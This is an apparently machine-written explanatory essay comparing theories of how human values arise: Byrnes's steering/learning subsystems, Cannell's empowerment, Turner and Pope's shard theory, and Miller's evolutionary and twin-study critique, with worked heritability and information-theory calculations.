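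The evidence that the circuit is in the brainstem comes mostly from other work. Yilmaz and Meister pointed out that the retinal cells most likely to be responsible all send signals to the superior colliculus, but they did not trace the rest of the pathway. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (2018) attributes escaping and freezing to separate circuits in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014) found in *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses* that the cortex affects how strongly cells in the colliculus react to a looming shape but not which shapes they prefer. This is good support for Byrnes's claim that the brainstem does not depend on the cortex to recognise the threat. According to *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* (2024),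 the looming test also works on zebrafish and locusts, and locusts have no cortex.

It is a little less certain that the response is innate. Yilmaz and Meister's mice had never seen a looming disc, but they were 8 to 12 weeks old and had weeks of ordinary visual experience. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022) reports tests on 12 mice aged 16 days, a few days after their eyes had opened. Eleven did not run, although four froze. Mice of that age also walk very slowly, so they may have been too young to run. A circuit can mature late without any learning, but these results alone do not rule out that ordinary visual experience helps it mature.

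### From a sweet taste to wanting a cake

Wanting a particular cake, unlike running from a hawk, requires a learned concept. Byrnes uses a half-joking example about prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake with cream and marzipan, to show how an innate drive can produce such a desire. He says he ate a slice a couple of years ago and has wanted another ever since.

By the time he sits down to eat the cake, his cortex has spent decades building a model of the world by predicting what he will see, hear and feel next. It can learn this way without reward, because it can check each prediction against what happens. The model already contains concepts such as marzipan, birthdays and himself eating, and it soon adds one for this cake.

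Then he takes a bite. Circuits in the Steering Subsystem respond to the sugar and fat and send a reward signal. The signal carries no information about cake, so the brain has to work out what caused the reward. Byrnes thinks it does this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which are mainly in the striatum and learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. In Marblestone's description, each one starts with inputs from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem, then keeps the connections that help it predict while the others weaken.

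A simplified calculation shows how an assessor can learn to predict reward from the cake rather than the café. Suppose it has one number for "prinsesstårta" and another for "café", both starting at zero, and predicts reward by adding the numbers for whatever is present. After each occasion, it changes those numbers by a tenth of the prediction error. A slice of cake in the café brings a reward of 1, so both numbers rise to 0.1. On the next visit there is no cake and no reward. The prediction was 0.1, so the error is −0.1 and the café's number falls to 0.09, while the cake's number stays at 0.1. After enough visits of both kinds, the cake's number approaches 1 and the café's approaches 0. This rule is too slow to explain why one slice was enough for Byrnes, so real brains must sometimes learn much faster or draw on what they have already learned about similar cakes.

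The most important Thought Assessor predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence. When he now imagines eating prinsesstårta or thinks about how to get some, the thought has high valence, and he tends to keep thinking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his family has a 5% chance of serving the cake on his birthday if he does nothing and a 60% chance if he drops hints. A plan's valence roughly follows how likely it is to get him the cake, so the thought of dropping hints is more attractive than the thought of doing nothing, and he drops them. The Steering Subsystem can still override the prediction. Someone who feels sick may find the thought of cake disgusting, whatever she learned about it before.

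He now wants this particular cake, just as the child in the earlier example came to want chocolate and not just any sugar. The specifics of the desire came from his model of the world. If he had grown up in Japan, the same innate circuits might have led him to want mochi.

Other Thought Assessors would predict other reactions, such as goosebumps, crying or running from a predator. In Marblestone's account of the theory, there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. Friendship and shame are harder to explain than a reaction to cake, and Byrnes has a separate account of social instincts.

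### Cannell and the drive to keep options open

In a 2015 essay, Cannell argued that the only innate things in the mind are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, which he compared to a computer's operating system. This is nearly the opposite of the view his intended readers had learned from Tooby and Cosmides, that the mind is a collection of evolved mechanisms. His evidence included experiments in which the auditory cortex of ferrets, rewired to receive signals from the eyes, learned to process vision.

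His account of taste is close to Byrnes's account of cake. Infants have basic taste detectors and a simple initial preference. As they grow up, their brains adjust that preference using feedback from digestion and general health, and many adults come to enjoy bitter drinks such as coffee and beer.

Cannell estimated that 99.999% of the information in an adult mind comes from culture and learning, but he did not show a calculation. Even if the figure were right, it would not settle much about values, because the remaining 0.001% could include the reward function, and changing a few lines of a reward function can change everything a learner ends up wanting.

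Byrnes agrees with much of this. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he says that a universal learning machine is an excellent starting point for understanding the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, as evolved modules are for the hypothalamus and brainstem. Both men think a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, but Byrnes expects more separate, specialised drives than Cannell does.

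They argued, for example, about why people like certain landscapes. When researchers show young children from different countries photographs of scenery, the children tend to prefer savannas with trees, and some evolutionary psychologists think this is because early humans lived in such places. Byrnes finds the story plausible. An animal in the wrong place may freeze, drown or starve before it can learn to avoid it, so a small innate reward for the look of a good habitat would be very useful. He suggests that the reward would respond to some crude visual pattern, which an abstract painting might also happen to match. He thinks an innate tree detector would be too complicated for a genome with about 25,000 genes and for the low-resolution vision of the superior colliculus.

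Cannell thinks people simply like looking at things that give them information, such as a river, which changes with the light and the weather and suggests places to explore. Byrnes replied that after three years, a view of the same river gives almost no information. Neither theory clearly predicts what people will hang on their walls, so the argument remained unresolved.

The larger disagreement is about empowerment. In everyday terms, this means having many options in the future. Klyubin and colleagues put it into mathematical form in 2005, and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its surroundings. In a common version it is

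E = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and I is the number of bits of information that the actions carry about that state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If chance plays no part, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. Imagine a robot on a large grid that can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. In the open it can reach 13 squares within two moves, which gives 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6, which gives 2.6 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner. If a broken robot can't move at all, its empowerment is zero.

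In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell argues that the drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun can all come from empowerment. He says reproduction is too distant a goal for a brain to plan for directly, but having more options helps with almost any goal, including reproduction. He cites artificial agents that maximise versions of empowerment and learn to use keys, open doors and escape predators without any other reward. He names sexual attraction and the mechanisms of love and altruism that tie people to family and allies as the main exceptions in humans. He also accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, since somebody who always kept her options open would never use any of them.

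Byrnes objects that infants can't work out which actions will give them more options in twenty years. He thinks evolution instead supplied many separate drives that roughly add up to empowerment. The fear of heights keeps people's options open by keeping them alive, but it involves no calculation about options. Similarly, a reputation for vengeance may make others treat a man carefully, but most vengeful people act out of anger and have not thought this through.

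Cannell replied that infants do learn this way. In his account, a baby tries to control whatever affects its world, beginning with its own limbs. It soon discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods matter a great deal, so it tries to control those too, and it comes to care about status without any innate drive to do so. This plausibly explains why babies wave their arms and drop spoons. It is much less convincing for dangers such as cliffs, where a child can't safely experiment. The account is harder to judge for status, because a strong innate drive and an early, universal lesson would produce much the same behaviour.

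Whether Cannell or Byrnes is right would affect the argument about complex values. If Cannell is right, much of what people want follows from one line of mathematics plus a few exceptions. Byrnes sees human drives as a long list of particular things that happened to help our ancestors, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

### Other supporters and the 2026 revision

Marblestone reached a similar position before he read Byrnes. He proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised cost functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce), each training a different part of the cortex. His *Asterisk* essay adopts Byrnes's two subsystems and adds evidence from animals. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. So many kinds would hardly be necessary if a single reward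 trained the whole brain.

Marblestone's best example is the songbird. A young bird listens to an older one, remembers its song, and practises thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals and the bird performs what it has learned. Byrnes's imaginary bird has a brainstem that can judge a song from birth, but a real bird has to learn the standard, so its genes may supply something closer to an urge to copy its elders. The example suggests that a reward function can depend on learned information and still have innate foundations. Marblestone nonetheless calls the theory far from validated in its details, and thinks that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

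Byrnes's survey of other people's views, which he expanded in January 2026, includes the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who explicitly supports a cortex that learns from scratch. George Ellis and Mark Solms come closest to the whole theory in a 2017 book that divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along similar lines. Most evolutionary psychologists would reject the theory, as would researchers who think evolution pretrains the cortex, so that it starts out like a neural network that has already learned useful things. Many neuroscientists have never considered the question in these terms. Byrnes is quite confident of his answer, mainly because assuming it has helped him explain a wide range of other findings. Evidence from newborns and the similarity of different areas of cortex provide some further support.

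The revision left Byrnes's neuroscience largely unchanged but added arguments for his most controversial claim, that even the desires people are proudest of come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and writer whose work influenced Byrnes, also divides the brain in two. But Byrnes thinks Hawkins is wrong to attribute noble aims, such as understanding the universe, to the cortex and only hunger, greed and lust to the older parts of the brain.

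*New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* gives several reasons for tracing all motives to the innate system. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would not come to pursue a goal such as justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. Byrnes also appeals to David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He argues that a cortex without rewards could learn only what is, so it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's principle.

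The MuZero example is good evidence that a learner needs some reward before it can want anything, but it doesn't show that wanting justice requires a reward specific to fairness or sympathy. A child rewarded only by food, warmth and having more options might still learn to care about fairness if the people around her made those rewards depend on it. Byrnes's rodent evidence counts against such a simple reward system, but it concerns a drive to look after pups, which is very different from a sense of justice.

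## The view that genes cannot refer to learned concepts

Byrnes's point about the mouse and the hawk makes human motives harder to explain. If genes can connect a reaction only to a detector whose location they also determine, they can't attach fear to the idea of death, or pleasure to the idea of justice, unless those ideas form in predictable places. In July 2022 Alex Turner extended this into a general argument about human values. He linked it to an earlier post by Byrnes on social instincts, and said he would not have had the idea without several discussions with Pope.

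### Finding a concept that does not exist yet

Turner begins with hypothetical engineers who want an AI to value trees for their own sake. They expect the AI to learn a model of the world that includes a fairly human concept of a tree, so they consider writing a goal that counts the trees in that model. But they have to write the goal before training, when the model is still empty, and they can't tell in advance which of the network's circuits will encode the concept or how. Turner calls such a concept "inaccessible" to the engineers.

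He thinks the same problem arises with genes and the human brain. A person's model of the world is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out random. Even the location of the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, so he sees little hope of predicting where a single concept such as death will end up.

Genes would need only about 34 bits (log₂ of 16 billion) to single out one of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex. The obstacle to referring to a learned concept this way is that the right 34 bits would differ from child to child.

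The senses are different, because genes do determine where sensory signals arrive. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to them and have it trigger a reward. Turner has no objection to circuits of this kind. He infers that genes cannot build circuits that detect whether a person is:

- thinking about death, family, gaining power or cheating on a partner
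- judging that somebody has higher status, or is running a scam
- facing a sunk cost (money or effort that is already spent and can't be recovered)
- considering tampering with her own reward system, which AI researchers call wireheading
- revising her basic picture of the world, for example on learning that animals consist of cells

Turner had previously assumed that genes could refer to learned concepts, for example by building a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about helping a friend and then produces reward. He now concluded that the innate machinery must be relatively simple. It would set up the brain's learning systems, its rewards and the settings for each region, and values and biases would emerge from these. He then had to explain, without such innate circuits, why most people care about others and why they still love their dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells.

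### The dispute over "inaccessible"

Turner's claim covers only what he calls direct specification, so it allows for traits that nearly everybody develops through learning. His example is the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. People reliably develop them because they are useful for seeing, much as image-recognition networks develop similar detectors, so Turner counts them as learned. He would also count the reluctance to abandon a sunk cost as learned if it came out of the brain's general learning process, even if every human had it. Pope added that he and Turner were not defending an extreme blank slate view. They wanted to know how genes manage to influence values as much as they clearly do.

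Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained that words such as "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for such a complicated subject. He said that one person might call a method roundabout while another counted it as direct specification, and he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner and Pope or only with their wording. Turner replied that he had considered writing that values "seem inaccessible". He kept the title because he strongly believed it, but accepted that it might present an inference as a fact. He thought he had defined direct specification clearly enough, but conceded that some ambiguity remained. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, in which the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticises shard theory, Byrnes quoted Turner's passage about death and said he wasn't sure he would have put it that way.

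Another commenter thought "directly specified" had no clear meaning and proposed a measurement instead. Let g be a person's genome, e the environment, b = f(g, e) the resulting brain, and h(b) some feature of that brain, such as an attitude to power. One can compare I(g; h), the information the genome carries about the feature, with I(e; h), the information the environment carries about it.

An invented example shows why this would not have satisfied Turner. Suppose half of a population carries a gene variant, and 90% of carriers grow up ambitious but only 10% of the rest do. The variant then carries about 0.53 bits of information about ambition, out of a possible 1. It might do so just by making praise more rewarding, without any circuit that detects thoughts about power. If everybody carried the variant, the figure would fall to zero, although the variant would have the same effect on each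 child. The figure measures how far genes account for differences between people, whereas Turner and Pope were asking about the mechanism, because they hoped AI developers could copy it.

Turner later conceded more to a reviewer of the essay, who objected that animals had elaborate systems for regulating their bodies long before they had a cortex, and that evolution could have tied the newer parts of the brain to those systems. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, and that genes may well have more access than he had supposed. He still wanted evidence that they can reach abstract concepts.

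### Three possibilities and their odds

In an appendix, Turner lists three possibilities and argues that at least one must be true:

- Genes have found a way to locate learned concepts, and AI developers could find one too.
- Genes have found a way, but developers cannot copy it.
- Genes cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting concepts and mental events.

Turner favours the view that genes have no method for referring to learned concepts. He thought this would be enormous news for AI alignment, as would a method that developers could copy. A copyable method would give engineers a working solution to study. If genes have no method, people come to love their families even though nothing in the brain ever specifically tied reward to the concept of family. Developers might then be able to shape an AI's values without first learning to read its concepts.

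These possibilities overlap, since genes might locate a handful of concepts and miss the rest. One commenter expected only a few innate links to concepts, but still thought that genes had a method for locating concepts and that this method would fail for minds much more capable than ours. Turner replied that if there were so few links, the commenter's position sounded more like his own.

He allowed that a workaround was possible, since evolution has had a great many attempts, even without foresight. He considered whether concepts might form in predictable positions relative to one another, but rejected this mainly because the brains of people born blind are organised so differently from those of sighted people. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at under 4%. After talking with Ngo, he gave 8% to the broader claim that genes have access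 to several interesting mental events. At the end of August 2022 he lowered his estimate to 3%, partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's criticism of the idea of innate behaviour.

He based these figures on judgement rather than data. He compared the proposed mechanisms to untested ideas for aligning AI, which often sound workable and then fail. He gave each mechanism little weight, then added some for evolution's many attempts and for clever solutions he hadn't thought of.

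In October 2024 he raised the figure to 30%. The reason was a training method that he had helped to develop, described in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, any example can change any weight in the network. Gradient routing multiplies the updates by numbers that depend on the example, usually 1 or 0, so that some examples can change only one part of the network. In simplified form, example i changes a weight w by

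Δw = −η mᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂w

where Lᵢ is the error on that example, η is the learning rate and mᵢ is the multiplier. If every text about viruses has a multiplier of 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere, knowledge of virology will build up in that region. The engineers then know roughly where it is without having to search for it.

Turner said it now seemed possible that genes do something like this in the cortex, but it was unclear whether they do. A biological version would need some innate signal to sort experiences as they arrive. Such a signal is easy to imagine for experiences involving people. A newborn's crude face detector could make one patch of cortex more changeable whenever a face is in view, and that patch might come to hold much of what the child learned about people. The sorting could be incomplete, because the method in *Gradient Routing* does not require a multiplier for every example.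 An innate signal for experiences involving sunk costs is much harder to imagine.

### How a taste for sugar becomes a motive concerning juice

Pope and Turner's answer to the puzzle was shard theory, which they set out in September 2022. The story of the baby and the lollipop covers the theory's first stage, and their main example, a baby with a pouch of juice, continues beyond that stage.

As with the lollipop, the sugar in the juice triggers a reward that strengthens whatever led up to it, including a tendency to grab the pouch when it is within reach. This tendency is useful only when a pouch is that close. But being close to a pouch now often leads to juice, so the brain also comes to favour turning towards a pouch at the edge of view, and later moving around to look for one.

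The temporal-difference rule from earlier shows roughly how reward can work backwards like this. Suppose holding the pouch has reached a value of 0.65 and seeing it across the room still has a value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and almost no discounting, the next time the baby sees the pouch and then gets hold of it, the value of seeing it rises by about 0.065 before any sugar arrives.

Meanwhile, the baby has been learning to predict the results of its own movements, which requires no reward. It can use these predictions to get what it wants. Pope and Turner imagine a very simple kind of planning, a rule that carries out a movement if the baby's model predicts that it will bring a pouch into view. As the model improves, the child can work out where the juice is likely to be and go there.

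By then the child has what Pope and Turner call a juice shard, which supports plans that lead to juice. No gene refers to juice or to pouches. Other rewards produce other shards, such as one for being near a friendly adult. A baby that turns towards the juice, then the adult, then the juice again will reach neither, so learning tends to eliminate this switching. Pope and Turner describe the outcome as a kind of bidding, in which shards favor or oppose plans and the strongest combination wins.

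A commenter noticed that neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a very old kind of fish, in similar terms. Regions of its forebrain bid for control of the muscles, and its striatum lets the strongest bid through. This resemblance gives some support to the idea of bidding, but it doesn't show where values come from, because the lamprey's bids are for behaviors such as mating and fleeing, which it may not have learned from simpler rewards.

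Shard theory implies that motives depend heavily on context. In Turner's example, a person probably cares more about his friend Bill when Bill is in the room. The person learned to care mostly while Bill or somebody else was in front of him, so seeing Bill activates what he learned.

Fear of death, Turner's original example, needs no special circuit on this account. One defender of the theory compared it to having an arm turn into a balloon animal. Evolution never prepared people for that, but anybody would hate it because an arm is useful for so many things they already want, and death interferes with nearly everything a person wants. The same defender pointed out that children often have to be told that death is bad or that it isn't just a long sleep, and thought that if the aversion were innate, it would appear as soon as they grasped the concept. A critic agreed that small children endanger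 themselves with no apparent fear, but suggested that an innate link might not take effect until the concept forms. How quickly children become afraid once they understand what death is would help decide between the two views.

### What follows if only direct wiring is impossible

If Turner is right that genes can't build a detector for any learned concept, then learning must play a part in every motive that involves such a concept, including love of family and the wish for justice.

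Turner also concludes that the innate machinery is simple. This does not follow from the argument alone, which limits what drives can respond to but not how many there are. Genes could build thousands of circuits as selective as the looming detector in mice, with rules for how they change with age, hunger or hormones, without ever referring to a learned concept. Turner uses "simple" to mean simpler than a circuit for detecting high status would have to be, just as the code for a machine-learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains. A few thousand lines of innate drives, which is roughly what Byrnes expects, would count as simple in that sense. Turner would need the capacity argument or direct evidence about the brain to show that there are few drives.

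He also disagrees that values are mostly adaptations. He thinks they are closer to exaptations, traits that serve a purpose other than the one selection shaped them for. In another exchange he pointed out that selection acts on genes, which affect an adult's motives only eventually. That is true, but selection can still favour a gene because of its eventual effects. For example, a gene might make newborns slightly more interested in faces. If its carriers grew up a little more attached to their relatives and so helped them more, the gene could spread for that reason. A biologist could reasonably call the attachment an adaptation, even though no circuit detects relatives and each child learned whom to love.

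Turner's favoured possibility covers only the "vast majority" of concepts, so it would still be true if people cared about a thousand concepts and genes had direct links to five of them. But if those five were parents, children, mates, rivals and status, they might explain a good deal of social life. Turner has said that the most important conclusions of shard theory require only that most important values and biases come from a relatively small set of innate circuits. A few exceptions would not refute the theory, but they could include the motives that AI developers would most like to copy.

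### Shard theory since 2022

Turner moved to experimental work at the end of 2022 because he wanted to have a more concrete effect and was tired of arguing online with people who told him his ideas were already well known. In a comment on *Unpacking shard theory as hunch, question, theory, and insight*, he accepted that calling the current version a theory may have been a mistake, since it did not yet make precise predictions.

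Turner gave an informal example of an AI that learns to solve mazes in which it starts on the left and the exit is always somewhere in the right half. He expected the AI to learn more than the single goal of reaching the exit. Part of it might simply favour going right. In 2023 he and his colleagues examined a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze, and found that it had several goals that depended on the situation. When they subtracted the internal signal associated with cheese, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the right-hand side of the maze. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like shards in a small network, but only indirect evidence about children.

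When Pope appeared on AXRP in June 2023, the host introduced shard theory as a "perspective" on alignment. Turner came to a similar view. In October 2024, he still thought the theory was broadly correct, but wished he had called it the "shard frame" and stated its claims as explicit propositions. He said that he and Pope had never explored the most interesting questions in much depth because they had underestimated how hard the basic ideas were to explain. He also found the theory harder to apply to chatbots than to systems that act in an environment. MATS's *Alex Turner*, a 2026 profile from a programme that trains alignment researchers, mentions shard theory as past work. He now works at Google DeepMind on making AI models behave consistently when irrelevant details change.

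Other people have mostly found the theory incomplete. In June 2024 a second essay called *Shard Theory* compared it with research on human learning. According to the essay, the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a signal with a reward, but the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people learn to value. For example, a child who hears that the juice has gone off may stop wanting it without tasting it. A contributor to the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory* considers the theory a better account of animals than of adult humans, because adults can think about their motives and try to make them more consistent. A mind that does this thoroughly might end up pursuing one goal or a few in every context.

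## The view that evolved adaptations and genetic differences still shape values

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a critique of shard theory. He liked its ambition and thought a revised version might be viable, but he considered the existing one too close to the blank-slate view of the mind. He thought Pope and Turner's acceptance of some innate rewards did not answer this objection, because even the strictest behaviourists, who explained behaviour by an animal's history of reward and punishment, accepted that sugar is innately rewarding.

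Miller made one argument about motives that all people share, based on how natural selection works, and another based on behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences are associated with differences in behaviour.

### What selection needs to know

Turner had argued that genes cannot attach fear to the idea of death because they cannot locate that idea in the brain. Miller replied that they don't need to locate anything. A new gene variant slightly changes how a body or brain develops, and it spreads if its carriers leave more descendants. Information about the finished brain never has to travel back into the DNA. If that were necessary, he argued, genes could not build a spine or a retina either.

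He also thought that the difficulty of imagining a mechanism was very weak evidence against one. Even a finger depends on thousands of genes and genetic switches that interact in ways biologists mostly can't follow, because selection never favoured genetic designs that people could understand. Yet genes still build fingers, hands and immune systems.

Some of Miller's evidence came from other animals. Jumping spiders have extra backward-facing eyes that detect predators, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. He said such bodies already encode a fear of death, whether or not the animal has any concept of dying. Animals of all kinds respond reliably to predators, mates, offspring and kin, so he inferred that the details of how genes build brains do not limit the evolution of minds very much.

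One commenter replied that Miller had answered a claim about development as if it were a claim about evolution. Selection can favour people who avoid dying, but that leaves open what the favoured genes do in a growing child. Genes seem to build a particular brainstem circuit for the blink reflex, and babies have this reflex at birth although they had no use for it in the womb. Babies are not born fearing death in the abstract or wanting banknotes, so those motives must take a lot of experience to develop.

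Turner's own reply was similar. He agreed that selection had shaped people a great deal, for example by making them tend to care more about their own group. He denied only that genes can directly build a detector for thoughts of death. Pope compared this limit to the laws of chemistry, which restrict how cells can work but give no reason to doubt that they work.

Miller's comparison with the spine is weaker than it looks. In a growing embryo, chemical signals distinguish head from tail and back from front, so each step can build on positions that earlier steps fixed. If a child's experience determines where in the brain the idea of death ends up, there may be no fixed position to build on. The immune system is a better comparison, but it helps both sides. Genes set up a process that produces a huge variety of antibodies, largely at random, and multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen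 to fit an invader, so they don't need to contain a separate antibody design for every germ. The system is plainly an adaptation, as Miller says, but it works by something very like learning.

### Letting the world supply the information

Miller also objected to how shard theorists use the word "learned". He cited an idea Tooby and Cosmides put forward in the late 1980s, that a genome will not encode information that the environment reliably provides. For instance, children need a working sense of how objects move, but genes do not have to encode everything about space, time and causes, because every child will encounter objects that fall and block each other.

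Miller compared this to how lungs grow, which they do properly only in air with the right mixture of gases. It would be peculiar to say that lungs learn their structure from the atmosphere. The relationship is also one-sided, since genes adapt over generations to use oxygen and gravity, which never change to help animals grow. He therefore thinks people trying to understand the design of a mind will usually learn more from the genetic side of development.

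On this view, a baby's attachment to the people who feed it could develop as reliably as a lung and be just as much a product of selection, even if every baby has to acquire it. Turner would call the attachment learned, as he does the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex. Much of this disagreement is about the word "learned", but Miller thought that using the word had harmed research. He said that because researchers assumed jealousy was learned, they were slow to ask what it was for, and so missed differences between jealousy over sex and jealousy over emotional commitment or resources.

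The argument applies only to things the environment has supplied for a great many generations. It could cover a feel for how objects fall and probably love for a parent, but not the wish to get out of debt. Miller accepts a limit of this kind, because he separates such regularities from cultural traditions. He also thinks most mammals share most of the fundamental values people would want an AI to have. This brings him closer to Byrnes, who attributes parenting and sociability in rodents to innate cells in the hypothalamus.

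### How twin studies measure heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. In *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025), Byrnes explains it by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less than it does now (high heritability), height somewhat less (medium heritability), and native language just as much (zero heritability).

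Researchers can't give everyone the same DNA, but they can compare two kinds of twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that differs between people. Suppose that a share A of the variation in a trait comes from genes whose effects simply add up, a share C comes from surroundings that twins have in common, such as their home, and the rest, E, comes from everything else, including errors of measurement. The correlations between twins should then be

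r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)], so C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical).

In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues collected virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, a total of 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. The heritability of an average trait is therefore 2 × (0.64 − 0.34) = 0.60, and the shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.34 − 0.64 = 0.04. The estimates reported in the original papers averaged 0.49 for heritability and 0.17 for shared environment. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers chose a statistical model for each study.

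The same formulas give very different results for different kinds of trait. This table applies them to some of the averages from Polderman and colleagues:

| Traits | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability (A) | Shared surroundings (C) | Everything else (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
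| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The calculation assumes, among other things, that nobody treats identical twins more alike just because they are identical. Researchers have tested this with families who were wrong about which kind of twins they had, and Byrnes quotes the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer as saying that the results generally support the assumption. The calculation also assumes that couples are no more alike genetically than strangers. People often choose partners who share their values, and if this makes couples genetically similar, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant DNA. The formula will then underestimate heritability and overestimate the effect of the home.

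If parents pass on an attitude by example in the same pattern as they pass on genes, researchers cannot separate cultural from genetic inheritance using data from ordinary families. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that researchers then need data from families split up by adoption or fostering.

### Values, politics and personality

Miller claimed that most values that differ between people and can be measured reliably are moderately heritable, and that many of them owe relatively little to the family home. Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of personal values, provides good support for this. It sorts values along two scales, one from concern for others to self-advancement and the other from openness to change to conservation. In most of the studies, identical twins were more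 alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and shared surroundings generally mattered less. Because this range leaves out the non-significant estimates, it probably makes values look more heritable than they are.

The table's figures for social values are much less favourable to Miller. The heritability of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be close to zero. The effect of shared surroundings is 0.33 by the formula and 0.27 in the reported estimates, one of the larger figures for any group of traits. Miller cited this meta-analysis to show that the family home typically has negligible effects. That is fair for the average trait and for personality, but not for social values.

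Results for politics suggest that studies disagree about how much the childhood home shapes values because some measure labels, such as party, and others measure attitudes. According to *Heritability: Five Battles*, Hatemi and McDermott found in 2012 that the childhood home has a strong effect on which political party people identify with, but not on how liberal or conservative they are overall. Religious affiliation follows the same pattern as party. Byrnes thinks that people often pick up a party where they grow up and keep it, then move towards the position within it that suits them, which depends more on their genes.

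Estimates of the heritability of personality depend on the kind of study. *Heritability of personality*, a 2015 meta-analysis, found an average of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in studies of families and adopted children. Byrnes suggests that such gaps arise because some traits depend on combinations of genes. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share about half of their variable genes but only about a quarter of the possible pairs. If a trait depends on pairs, its similarity between relatives therefore falls quickly as they become more distant. His example is sports injuries, which might require both a taste for thrills and weak bones.

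This is plausible, but the personality correlations in the table, 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins, have almost exactly the two-to-one ratio that simple additive effects would produce. A small effect of shared surroundings could be hiding the effects of gene combinations, since it makes fraternal twins more alike. The gap could also mean that some of the twin method's assumptions are wrong.

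### Estimates from DNA

Researchers can now estimate heritability without twins by measuring the DNA of large numbers of people and checking whether those who are more genetically similar also have more similar traits. Most of these studies cover only common variants, the places in the genome where many people differ. *Personality Genomics* puts the heritability from common variants at 5% to 15% for reliably measured personality traits, with a median of about 10%. This is far below estimates from twin studies, partly because the method misses much of the effect of rare variants and all of the effect of combinations of variants.

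Whole-genome sequencing also detects rare variants. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares recent heritability estimates from sequencing with those from twin studies. For height, sequencing gives about 0.7 and twin studies about 0.8. For body mass index (weight relative to height), sequencing gives about 0.3 and twin studies about 0.7. The paper suggests that combinations of genes may account for much of the larger gap.

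Comparable sequencing estimates for personal values do not yet seem to exist. The twin figures are roughly right if values resemble height, but if they resemble body mass index, the additive effect of genes is less than half of what twin studies suggest, although identical twins would still be just as similar.

In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that better methods will measure precisely. Heritability depends on the population. For example, if half the people in a country suddenly died at random, the heritability of lifespan there would fall sharply even though nobody's genes had changed.

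### How a learned value can be heritable

Pope was surprised that Miller read shard theory as a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variance in a typical trait, including values. He thought the theory ruled out only extreme genetic determinism, because it concerned the mechanism.

Turner had already answered a similar objection with the example of mathematics. Mathematical skill is heritable, but our ancestors had little use for algebra, so genes are unlikely to contain a circuit for it. People might instead inherit differences in how well certain brain regions learn, and those regions might later be used for mathematics. One of Miller's own studies supports the same point. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported that time spent talking and texting on mobile phones was heritable, although our ancestors had no phones. A person who inherits a strong liking for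 company will probably send more messages.

Byrnes accepts the twin evidence and has often used it. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he argues that learning from rewards naturally produces heritable personalities, because people inherit somewhat different reward functions. As they change jobs, friends and cities, they try many ways of living and settle into the ones they find most rewarding. Identical twins who grew up apart would therefore tend to end up with similar ways of living.

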